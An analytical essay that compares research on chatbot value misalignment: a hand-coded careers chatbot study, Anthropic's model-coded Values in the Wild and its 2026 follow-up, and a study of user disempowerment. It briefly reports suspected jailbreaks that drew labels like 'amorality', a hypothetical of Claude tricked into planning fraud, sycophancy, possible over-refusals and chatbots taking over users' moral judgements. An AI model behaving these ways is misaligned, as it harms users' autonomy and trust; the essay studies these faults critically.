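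A third user was interested in information networks and received advice on networking. The value is truthfulness, the misalignment is misunderstanding, and the adverse effect is that the chatbot failed to interpret the input correctly. The advice itself may have been true, so truthfulness in this codebook covers more than factual accuracy. A high count for it would not by itself mean that the chatbot often gave false information.

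In three of the study's other examples, the chatbot made a suggestion that clashed with what the user had said, but the coders recorded each under a different value. It suggested teaching to someone who no longer wanted to teach, which they recorded as a failure of attentivity. It suggested studying informatics to someone who had ruled that out, which they recorded as a failure of helpfulness. It ignored a user's practical skills and proposed intellectual careers, which they recorded under sensitivity. It is hard to see why the codes differ, though the full conversations may justify them, and coders could give a reply more than one code. Choices like these affect the total for each value.

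The chatbot answered a user's "Hi!" with "Dear Sir", which the study records only as excessive politeness. Even this greeting would fit two values. It is also presumptuous by the codebook's definition, because the user had not disclosed being a man.

### From 1,034 observations to 585 cases

Three coders worked under the guidance of the lead researcher. They first settled the definitions in a joint session, then coded separate parts of the material on their own and met regularly to discuss it. For each of the 593 replies, a coder considered all nine values, which makes 5,337 judgements. Where a reply fell short, the coder chose one or more misalignments, or "other" if none fitted, and described the adverse effect.

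This produced 1,034 observations. The team went through them together in a workshop. They created, removed, merged and split codes, and tightened the definitions. They reclassified everything marked "other", relabelled entries they disagreed on and deleted those they decided were not problems. They also voted on the most typical example of each misalignment. At the end, 585 cases remained.

The workshop thus reduced the list by 43%. The study doesn't report how many of the 449 lost entries were due to each kind of change, which makes the reduction hard to interpret. The coders may have judged well the first time if most of these entries were duplicates or the result of merged codes. But if most were faults that the group later decided were not faults, then a single coder's verdict was often unreliable and the workshop was badly needed.

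The study found 585 cases of misalignment among 593 replies. One reply can have several faults, so almost every reply was faulty only if hardly any had more than one. The study does not report how many replies had no fault.

### Attentivity, clarity and gender bias

The chatbot undermined the value of attentivity most often (25.80%) and clarity least often (6.07%). Motnikar and colleagues call these percentages of "cases", but they match the 593 replies rather than the 585 cases, since 153 of 593 is 25.80% and 36 of 593 is 6.07%. So roughly one reply in four showed some form of forgetting or repetition.

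The rate was probably even higher among replies in which forgetting was possible. The first reply in a session cannot repeat an earlier reply or forget an earlier message. Excluding one first reply for each of the 187 sessions leaves 406 replies. If the coders applied the definitions strictly, all 153 lapses were among those 406, a rate of 38%.

On the other hand, counting the same lapse in every reply it affected raises the total for attentivity more than for clarity. If the chatbot ignored a user's remark throughout a five-reply session, that could add four or five to the attentivity total, while an unclear sentence counts only once. The gap would probably be smaller if the study had counted sessions with at least one lapse, though attentivity might well still come first.

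Motnikar and colleagues describe the misalignments with truthfulness as infrequent but severe, because a false answer can affect a decision about someone's working life. They did not score severity, so a wrong salary range and a stray "hello" each count as one misalignment. Memory's high percentage therefore doesn't show that it was the chatbot's most serious problem.

Motnikar and colleagues divide gender bias, the public's main complaint, among four of the nine values instead of listing it as a value or as one of the 32 misalignments. The chatbot has to recognise when gender is relevant (prudence), give an answer that suits the user (helpfulness), address the user properly (courtesy) and do so consistently (coherence). For someone who has to fix the chatbot, this is more useful than being told "it's biased", because a wrong form of address and a stereotyped list of jobs are different faults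 and probably need different repairs.

But this division makes it impossible to tell from the results how often the chatbot showed gender bias, because each of the four values also covers faults that have nothing to do with gender. Coders also can't always see bias in a single reply. Suppose the chatbot suggests nursing, teaching and accountancy to a woman. Each suggestion may be sensible, and the bias appears only if men who describe the same interests receive a different list. To detect it, researchers would have to compare many replies, or ask the chatbot the same question twice and change only the user's sex.

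### Why the study reports no agreement coefficient

Motnikar and colleagues deliberately report no kappa, alpha or percent agreement for any part of their coding. They followed collaborative qualitative analysis, a team procedure that Richards and Hemphill developed for physical education research (*A practical guide to collaborative qualitative data analysis*, 2018). A team drafts a codebook from part of its material, tests it on fresh material, applies it to everything and settles disagreements by discussion. According to Motnikar and colleagues, the procedure rules out using reliability measures as signs of validity because they may oversimplify the data. Richards and Hemphill say more mildly that they "struggle with" applying quantitative ideas of reliability to qualitative work, and they prefer a clear protocol followed by discussion.

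There is a good case for this. Motnikar and colleagues argue that value judgements depend heavily on who makes them, and the reply about mental health problems supports their view. A coder who has lived with depression might find it condescending where two colleagues find it sympathetic. That coder may be right, yet the difference would count as error in a coefficient. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, warn that pursuing reliability can make researchers less sensitive to nuance and can push minority perspectives aside. They also looked at qualitative papers from two leading conferences on how people use computers, and found that only 32 of the 251 papers that described their analysis reported a coefficient.

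High agreement does not prove validity. Discussion among the original coders also can't show whether another team using the same codebook would get a figure close to 25.80%. McDonald and colleagues distinguish agreement, which coders can reach by talking, from reliability, which requires them to apply the same code independently. The coders in the careers study reached agreement, but the study gives no evidence of reliability.

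Consensus also doesn't protect a coder with an unusual view. Colleagues can talk that coder round in a workshop as easily as a statistical method can discount the view, and Richards and Hemphill themselves warn that graduate students may hold back in front of faculty members. The workshop leaves a record only of the group's decision, whereas an agreement coefficient calculated beforehand would at least have shown that someone disagreed.

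The argument from subjectivity is also hard to reconcile with the philosophy behind the codebook. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, hold that values exist independently of people's preferences, opinions and cultural conventions, much as geometric principles do, and that people become aware of them through feeling. If so, when two coders separately recoil from the same reply, their agreement is some evidence that they have detected something real. Followers of this philosophy might answer that people differ in how well they perceive values, but then it would be useful to know how much the coders differed.

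Under McDonald and colleagues' guidance, the careers study should have a reliability coefficient for its percentages but doesn't need one for its catalogue of 32 misalignments. Researchers can do without a coefficient while they are still developing codes, because disagreement at that stage is a source of ideas. Even if the three coders overlooked a misalignment, developers could still check the 32 they found. McDonald and colleagues recommend a coefficient when coders work on different parts of the data, when they apply codes fixed in advance and when findings depend on how often a code occurs. They see a greater need for one the more interpretation the coding requires. All of this applies to the percentages except the fixed codes, since the team kept revising its codebook. McDonald and colleagues also list replication as a reason to calculate a coefficient, and Motnikar and colleagues present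 their method as one that others can replicate.

### Split coding and overlapping coding

Researchers can have two or more people code the same replies separately and compare the results, or they can split the replies so that each has one coder. Richards and Hemphill call the first method "consensus coding" and consider it more rigorous but slower. Motnikar and colleagues reached a consensus at their workshop, but they split the coding because their material was large and repetitive and they wanted to capture more information.

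When coders split the replies between them, a difference between coders can be mistaken for a difference between replies. Suppose the three coders had shared the 593 replies equally. An attentivity rate of 25.8% could then mean that all three found lapses in about a quarter of their replies, or that one found them in 40% and the other two in about 19% each. In the second case, reporting the rate to two decimal places, as 25.80%, would overstate its precision. Separate rates for each coder would have been easy to report. If the coders had received their sessions at random, a large gap between these rates would have pointed to a difference in strictness.

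The workshop corrected some of these differences. The team reviewed the 1,034 observations, so it could remove false alarms, but the observations did not include faults that a reply's only coder had missed, and nobody describes going back to look for them. The workshop therefore raised the precision of the coding but did little for its recall. The same problem affects any code created during the workshop, because coders had not been looking for that fault when they first read the replies. Richards and Hemphill's procedure reduces this risk by having researchers finish testing the codebook before applying it to all the material, including what they have already coded.

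### What a double-coded sample would have shown

A modest overlap would have been enough. McDonald and colleagues used one when they sorted 650 papers by whether the research was qualitative. Two of them coded the same 30 papers and agreed on all of them. They then both coded another 70, disagreed on seven and obtained a kappa of 0.85 before dividing the remaining papers between them.

For the careers chatbot, two coders could both have coded the same quarter of the material, about 47 sessions or roughly 150 replies. They would have had to do so before discussing it. Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* advises researchers to reserve a fresh set for this purpose.

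At the reported rates, each coder would have flagged about 39 of the 150 replies for attentivity and nine for clarity. Suppose the coders agreed on 30 of the attentivity flags and five of the clarity flags.

| | Attentivity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders flag | 30 | 5 |
| Only the first flags | 9 | 4 |
| Only the second flags | 9 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 102 | 137 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.53 |
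| 95% confidence interval | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.85 |

In these invented results, each coder would have missed nine replies that the other flagged for attentivity, which suggests that a single coder overlooks a fair number of lapses. The interval for clarity is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The true intervals would be even wider, because replies from the same session resemble one another.

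Double-coding a quarter of the material would mostly fail to measure agreement on individual misalignments. The 585 cases average about 18 per misalignment, so the sample would contain only four or five examples of a typical one. Motnikar and colleagues could fairly have said that 32 separate kappas would be worthless. But they report their percentages by value, and a double-coded sample would have worked for the more common values. It would also have shown which codes the coders confused. If one coder regularly chose dismissiveness where another chose forgetting, the team could have merged the two codes or written a rule for choosing between them.

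### Are these ethical failings?

The study's list of misalignments includes telling an ill person to take up an unsuitable job, which is plainly a serious ethical failure. It also includes "Dear Sir" and, as an example of syntactic unclarity, "unnecessary passive language". These two less obviously belong on the list, since most editors would call them faults of style.

Motnikar and colleagues do not address the objection, but their framework suggests an answer. Spiekermann and Winkler describe ethics as the creation of value, and they prefer values to rights as a basis for design because values cover more. Beauty and transparency, for example, matter to people although no human right protects them. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, argues that even a practical value such as help in a shop has to do with ethics, because anything around us,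 including technology, can carry value, and thinking ethically means seeing and designing the environment in that light. On this view, a badly built sentence is an ethical matter because it makes it harder for jobseekers to get advice they need, and it does the most harm to people who read with difficulty.

Tone can matter in the same way. Spiekermann contrasts how two voice assistants replied in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. If millions of people, including children, hear one of these replies whenever they are unhappy, that reply may affect how they come to think about sadness, even though neither contains a factual error.

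This is a reasonable argument for including courtesy and clarity, but a weaker one for making them core values. Spiekermann writes that core values should be intrinsic, or wanted for their own sake, and gives friendship, dignity and knowledge as examples. People want clear sentences mainly because they want to understand something. By that test, clarity looks more like a value quality that serves knowledge, just as quick access to staff serves helpfulness in the shop. The same seems true of coherence. A codebook that treated clarity and coherence as value qualities would have fewer core values and might make it easier to see what was at stake in each fault.

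The framework includes trivial faults and relies on ranking values to separate them from serious ones. Motnikar and colleagues agree that avoiding excessive politeness is arguably less critical than giving accurate information about jobs, and they leave developers to set priorities for their own setting. The study itself does not rank the values, so "value misalignment" in its results means any way a reply fell short of a good one, from a pompous greeting to advice that could lead someone to lose their livelihood.

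## Values in 308,210 Claude conversations, coded by a language model

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to code 308,210 conversations, and no human read any of them. The researchers work at Anthropic, and both the chatbot in these conversations and the model that coded them were versions of Anthropic's Claude. By contrast, three people coded the careers chatbot's 593 replies by hand.

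While Motnikar and colleagues looked for replies that undermined a value, Huang and colleagues looked for the values that Claude's replies express, good or bad. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, so "rule-breaking" and "honesty" can both count as values. The study bears on misalignment only indirectly, through a few labels for values that Anthropic did not want to see in Claude's replies.

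### From 700,000 conversations to 308,210

Huang and colleagues drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations that individual users of Claude.ai held between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91.0% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku then rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required, from level 1 (purely objective) to level 4 (purely subjective). The researchers kept the conversations rated 3 or 4, which were 44.0% of the sample.

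The prompt for this filter gives "What's the capital of France?" as an example of level 1 and "Should I change careers?" as an example of level 4. The filter makes sense for a study of values, since naming a capital reveals little about a chatbot's values. But it removes many of the questions that a chatbot can get plainly wrong. "Do I need a visa for Japan?" and "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" both fall on the objective side, and a false answer to either could do real damage. The filter would also have excluded the careers chatbot's wrong claim about Sunday opening hours.

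### What the model coder had to do

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and, without a codebook, listed the values in the assistant's messages in one to four words each. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant helps the user achieve their values, promotes values through its own choices, raises values the user had not mentioned, or redirects a request. If a user complains that their job doesn't match their role and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the model might write "personal agency".

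To protect users' privacy, the coder recorded a user's values only if the user stated them outright. Using another prompt, it sorted Claude's response to the user's values into one of seven types, from strong support to strong resistance.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the prompts on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In one, a user asks for proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The chatbot sets out both views and declines to take a side, even when the user presses it. The coder recorded "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise", which all seem fair. However, the chatbot also mistranslates *maysir*, the Arabic term for gambling, as "deceit", an error that a list of expressed values does not capture. The response type is also doubtful, because the coder chose "neutral acknowledgment" even though the prompt defines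 any case where the assistant declines to answer as strong resistance.

### How Clio works

The researchers ran these prompts through Clio, Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having people read them. Researchers later used it to look for signs that Claude disempowered its users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a sequence of steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes down the attributes the researchers want, such as the topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
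2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
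5. A model audits the summaries and removes every group whose summary still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. It says the audit grades each summary from 1 (includes names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (includes only general details).

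Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, against 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries. Running Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. But the accuracy test covered topics, and it is much easier to tell that a conversation is about gardening than which values lie behind a reply, so the 94% is weak evidence that Clio codes values accurately.

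### What Clio stops researchers from checking

The careers team could reread any reply its coders disagreed about, but Huang and colleagues could not check their coder's labels this way. The language model found "professionalism" in 22.9% of conversations, and they could not read a hundred of those to see whether the label fitted.

Clio also returns counts for groups rather than a row for each conversation, so the researchers could relate only two attributes at a time. To find out how often Claude repeated a user's own value while resisting the user, they had to draw a new sample, split it by response type and run the extraction again on each part. Huang and colleagues have published the taxonomy and the frequency of each value, which others can reanalyse, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the coding against the original conversations.

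The minimum sizes matter most for anyone looking for misalignment, because they hide a fault that happened to only one user, however serious it was. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. These limits come from policy as much as from technology. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

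### A taxonomy of 3,307 values

The coder produced 3,307 distinct labels for Claude's values and 2,483 for users' values. The researchers organized Claude's labels into a hierarchy to make them manageable. They grouped the labels by embedding, then had a model propose a broader category for each group and remove duplicates. They assigned each label to the broader category that fit it best and had the model rename each category to match its contents. They repeated this for each level, then reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names that seemed unclear or inaccurate.

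The 3,307 values are grouped into 266 clusters, which are grouped into 26 larger clusters and then into five domains. The percentages in the table are shares of all the times the coder recorded a value.

| Domain | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Getting things done well, efficiency, quality |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic, careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
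| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression, wellbeing |

The lower levels keep distinctions that a short list would lose, such as the one between "patient autonomy" in a medical conversation and "team autonomy" at work.

The number of domains is not a discovery, because the researchers told the algorithm to produce five. The middle levels are partly accidental as well. The formula for the hierarchy shrinks each level by the same ratio:

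ratio = (5 / 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

This would give about 380 and 44 clusters, but the actual figures are 266 and 26, presumably because the model merged many duplicates. A different setting would have produced different categories and percentages, though this doesn't make the taxonomy wrong.

Other researchers have since used the taxonomy as a fixed codebook. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses its second level to classify the values in models' arguments about everyday moral dilemmas, but warns that the list reflects one family of models in assistant-style chats. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) turns the clusters into short definitions that researchers can add to a model's instructions to make it pursue one value above all others. Both papers rely on a list of values that Claude's replies promote, which has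 few categories for faults like those in the careers study.

### The most common values

Claude's five most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The coder recorded an average of 4.0 values per conversation and found none in 1.4%. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120. Users' values were more evenly spread, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%.

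These figures show how often a value stood out to the coder, not how often Claude lived up to it. A clarity figure of 16.6% doesn't mean the other 83.4% of conversations were unclear. The careers study's clarity percentage counts lapses, so the two percentages can't be compared.

Many of the rarer values depend on the task. To find these, Huang and colleagues compared the observed count O of a value in a task with the count E expected if the two were unrelated:

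r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. With 3,307 values to compare, the researchers treated r above 4.33 as significant. "Historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for questions about controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" was prominent in relationship advice. They read a higher score as a stronger association, but r also grows with the size of the log. If a task makes up a tenth of 308,210 conversations, a value that appears in 1.3% of that task's conversations and 1% of the whole log would pass the threshold.

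### Support and resistance

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all subjective conversations | Share where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| No values from the user | 35.7% | – |

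Reframing means that Claude accepted the user's concern but offered another way of looking at it. It often occurred in conversations about mental health or relationships. Strong resistance was most common when users wanted harmful or explicit material.

The study gives two figures for how often users expressed values. The table gives 64.3% of conversations, but elsewhere Huang and colleagues report that users' values were absent from 54.9%, and so present in 45.1%. The two figures differ by about 59,000 conversations and come from different prompts. The lower figure comes from the prompt that listed users' values, which accepted only explicit statements. The higher figure comes from the prompt for response types, which also counted values the user "strongly implies". Anyone who quotes a rate of support or resistance among users who expressed values therefore has to say which definition they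 are using.

Neither support nor resistance is in itself a sign of misalignment. Strong resistance includes every refusal, so the 3.0% may contain fair questions that Claude should have answered. Motnikar and colleagues would have coded those refusals as failures of helpfulness. Strong support may include sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% under strong resistance. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is proper responsiveness or sycophancy. To find out, someone would have to read the conversations and judge whether the agreement was warranted.

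### Rare labels and suspected jailbreaks

The study comes closest to searching for misalignment when it examines rare labels. These included "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", none of which Anthropic trains Claude to express. Each appeared in fewer than 0.16% of conversations (about 490), and most appeared in about 0.01% (31). Because the labels clustered around particular tasks, Huang and colleagues suspected jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. They passed these leads to Anthropic's safety teams.

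The coder describes everything in neutral terms, and a person then scans the list of labels for outliers. This is a clever use of a descriptive study, because nobody had to decide beforehand what a bad reply would look like.

But 0.16% is not a misalignment rate, or even an upper limit on one. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the suspected jailbreaks were real, so the method's precision is unknown, and some may have been harmless. Reviewers of the coder's work found it hard to separate the values in a text from the values of the assistant that wrote it. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, for example, "religious devotion" shapes the words, but it's not clear that Claude endorses it. Similarly, "dominance" might come from the villain of a short story.

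Recall is probably the bigger problem. If a user tricks Claude into planning a fraud in detail, a coder that looks for expressed values could reasonably write "thoroughness" and "strategic thinking", and the conversation would be hard to find among the thousands of others with the same labels. Subtler misalignments are even less likely to stand out. The reply about mental health problems that the careers team coded as condescension would very likely count as "empathy" here. A reply that ignores a painful disclosure expresses no odd value, because the problem is what it leaves out.

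Tamkin and colleagues had already tried a more direct search. They had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). In one cluster where they disagreed, unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations. This gives some idea of what one detector misses, but Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's rating as the truth, so the comparison couldn't reveal problems that both missed.

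### What the 94% and 98.8% mean

Huang and colleagues report that six human reviewers confirmed the subjectivity filter's decisions 94% of the time and the values extracted from Claude's replies 98.8% of the time. The reviewers checked the coder's output on 90 conversations for the filter and 80 for the other prompts. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback, so Anthropic's staff could read them without breaching anyone's privacy, but none came from the sample under study. Users may be more likely to submit conversations that delighted or annoyed them, so these might be easier or harder to code than ordinary ones.

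| What the reviewers checked | Conversations | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: subjective or not | 90 | 97.8% |
| Filter: exact level from 1 to 4 | 90 | 94.4% |
| Claude's values | 80 | 98.8% |
| Users' values | 80 | 93.8% |
| Response type | 80 | 90.0% |

The main text appears to quote the wrong accuracy for the filter that separates subjective from objective conversations. It gives 94%, but that figure matches the filter's accuracy on a stricter test, choosing the exact level of subjectivity. The filter was 97.8% accurate in deciding which conversations to keep in the study.

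The 98.8% figure needs more caution. It corresponds to 79 of 80 conversations, and the study reports a margin of 3.3 points either way, which would extend past 100%. A standard 95% interval runs from about 93% to just under 100%. That is still high, but the standard was easy to meet. Reviewers approved or rejected the model's answer rather than coding the conversations independently. They thought of the values they would have listed, then checked whether the model's list covered these well and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the conversation.

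A reviewer can approve many different lists of values for the same reply. In another of the WildChat examples, a chatbot shortens some product titles and the coder records "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". A reviewer would probably accept that list, but might equally accept "professionalism", "responsiveness" and "conciseness", which shares no label with the first. If so, approval shows that the labels are reasonable, but not that another coder would find professionalism in 22.9% of conversations. Seeing the model's answer first can also sway a reviewer who has no firm view.

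The check also doesn't show that the rare labels are accurate. At a rate of 0.16%, 80 conversations would contain about 0.13 cases of a label like "dominance", so the reviewers probably saw none. Reviewers rejected one in ten response-type labels, and even a lower error rate could distort a small category. If the coder wrongly assigned strong resistance to 1% of the other conversations, those mistakes would account for about a third of the reported 3.0%. Huang and colleagues write that reviewers found it especially hard to tell degrees of support and resistance apart.

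The researchers did not measure agreement between reviewers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. With thousands of possible labels, exact agreement would have been too strict a test. It would have been fairer to have two people read the same conversations, without seeing the model's labels, and mark whether each of the 26 broader clusters was present. Their answers could then have been compared with each other and with the model's.

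### Claude as the judge of Claude

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a coder from the same model family might be biased. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, so Claude may be quick to see helpfulness. They reply that this closeness could also make the coding more accurate, because Claude may better understand the principles behind another Claude model's replies. They add that their prompts don't mention that the assistant is Claude, though the coder could often have recognised it. The prompts for values and response types don't mention it, but the prompt for the subjectivity filter begins by describing "a conversation between Claude, an AI assistant, and a user".

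The reply about accuracy is plausible but untested. Human approval is weak evidence, since a reviewer will seldom object to the label "helpfulness" after reading a polite, competent answer. The prompt also makes that label more likely, because its first instruction is to look for places where the assistant helps users achieve what they value. Changing the coder wouldn't remove this problem. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) applies nearly the same instructions to other models, so its results may be skewed in the same way.

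Some of the study's figures are evidence against a simple bias in which a model favours itself. The coder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found helpfulness in 24.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.5% of those with the older Claude 3 Opus. Within software development the gap reversed, with helpfulness in 17.5% of the Opus conversations and 9.0% of those in the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. The overall gap therefore seems to have more to do with what people used each model for. But both are Claude models, so the comparison can't show whether the coder favours the family as a whole. Researchers could test this without any privacy problem by having Claude and another company's model code the same WildChat conversations.

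### The 2026 follow-up

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* revisited the 3,307 values with newer models and a tighter coding method. The researchers grouped the values by hand into 339. They sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, spread evenly over three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, and had Claude mark each of the 339 values as present or absent. This makes the coding easier to check, because two coders with the same list can be compared value by value. That was hardly possible when the model could invent its own labels.

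The researchers reduced the list of values to four axes, such as warmth against rigor and deference against caution, by looking for values that tend to occur together. After they controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth. The differences were small. Opus 4.7's largest lean, towards caution, was 0.24 standard deviations from the average.

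The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations. Averages are also poorly suited to finding rare faults, because a few dozen conversations labelled "amorality" would barely move a model's position on any axis.

They may be more useful for common, mild misalignments. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Claude leans towards warmth in Hindi and rigor in Russian, so the first person may come away with a better opinion of the plan. If the plan is bad, that warmth could undermine truthfulness. But Claude might just be more polite in Hindi while making the same criticisms, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the variation is desirable. It proposes measuring these profiles before and after each release and testing whether they correlate with problematic behaviour. That test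 would require judging separately which replies were bad.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, including those for its own conversations. The researchers reviewed some of the output by hand and tested the coder on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out that it treats languages differently. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the profiles match how its staff and users describe the models. The Decoder points out that this is not an independent check, since the profiles largely match what Anthropic had already said about them.

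## Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations, rated by severity

The careers chatbot's codebook has no code for autonomy, and a reply that takes over a user's decision can look helpful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 1,499,397 conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. A Claude model coded the conversations, as in *Values in the Wild*, but it rated each one's severity using a fixed codebook instead of inventing labels. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

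### What counts as disempowerment

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect what they really value, or their actions don't match their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it makes any of these problems worse for the user.

The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell him that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might press him to put jobs above nature, although he cares more about nature. Or he might understand the facts and know what he values but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the chatbot that misstates his position.

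Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations and that each person has to discover for themselves. Two of the three forms of disempowerment therefore depend on what the particular user values, unlike the codes in the careers study, so the same advice could disempower one person and suit another. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment in itself. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

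### Potential and actual disempowerment

This definition is hard to apply to a log, which rarely shows what a user values. Someone who asks for a break-up message and sends it unchanged may have wanted to say exactly what it said. The researchers therefore mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their own health. This control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

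Reality distortion potential arises when the chatbot's replies could give the user false beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgements to the chatbot, and action distortion potential arises when they hand it decisions or actions that involve their values. The last two ratings therefore depend heavily on what the user does. If a user keeps asking for verdicts on minor matters, the conversation can count as mild value judgement distortion potential "even if the AI responds appropriately", so a rating above "none" doesn't always mean a reply contained a value misalignment.

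The researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that disempowerment had really happened, which they called "actualized" disempowerment. For reality distortion, the user only had to state clearly that they had adopted a false belief or acted on one. For values and actions, the user had to have followed the chatbot's influence and then regretted or disowned the result, as in "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired."

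Rates of actualized reality distortion and actualized action distortion are not comparable. People who have just accepted a conspiracy theory often say so in the conversation, but people who regret sending a message are counted only if they return to the same conversation and blame the chatbot.

### The four-level scale

The coder rated each form of disempowerment potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table applies the scale for value judgements to four invented conversations with a woman whose elderly father can no longer live alone.

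| Level | Wording of the scale | Invented conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot "helps user clarify their own values" without imposing a judgement | She asks whether choosing a care home would be selfish. The chatbot asks what worries her most and describes how other families have seen it. She decides on a trial month. |
| Mild | The user "occasionally seeks AI's opinion on values" but keeps authority | She asks once whether she was wrong to skip a Sunday visit. The chatbot says she was. She answers that she was exhausted and will ring him instead. |
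| Moderate | The user "regularly uses AI for value judgments" and the chatbot becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | Over ten messages, she asks whether a care home is selfish, whether her brother is right to be angry and whether she should feel guilty. The chatbot gives a verdict each time. |
| Severe | The user "systematically outsources moral judgment" | Over 50 messages, she asks for verdicts on the care home, her marriage, her job and how she raises her son. She accepts them all and writes that she trusts the chatbot's judgement above her own. |

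One firm verdict on a missed visit is rated mild because little is at stake and she keeps her own view. The conversation about guilt is moderate because the requests form a pattern on a serious matter. The last conversation is severe because it covers several major areas of her life and she openly puts the chatbot's judgement above her own. Under the full instructions, the coder weighs how often such exchanges occur, how much is at stake, how confident the chatbot sounds and whether the user pushes back.

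Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system risks disempowering users whenever it substitutes its values for theirs, however good its intentions, and the severity scale reflects this view. If a father asks whether he was wrong to hit his son and the chatbot firmly says yes, the reply could be rated "moderate". The instructions list child welfare as a high-stakes subject, and one very confident verdict on a high-stakes decision can be enough for that rating. Many people would think the reply was right, and a coder who thinks some moral questions have clear answers would set the threshold differently.

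The scale also leaves out some flattery. If a user calls his brother selfish and the chatbot merely agrees, this does not count as value judgement distortion under the instructions, because the judgement was the user's own. But agreeing with a user's false claim about the world does count as reality distortion. The boundary between the two scales is unclear in places. The instructions treat "You're a narcissist" as a factual claim, which belongs under reality distortion, yet a summary of severe value judgement distortion describes Claude labelling users' partners "narcissistic".

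### Four amplifying factors

The coder used the same four levels to rate conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. The rates below for the severe level are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Amplifying factor | Meaning | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | The user places the chatbot's judgement above their own | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment | The user forms a strong emotional bond with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
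| Reliance and dependency | The user needs the chatbot to get through the day | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in crisis, isolated or going through a major upheaval | 1 in 300 |

Disempowerment potential was more common where these factors were more severe. But part of this link comes from overlapping definitions in the codebook. Trusting the chatbot's judgement above one's own is a criterion for severe value judgement distortion potential, and authority projection is defined in almost the same words. The same model also rated both from the same conversation, which could inflate the link. The link with vulnerability is more informative, because a user can be in crisis without delegating anything to the chatbot.

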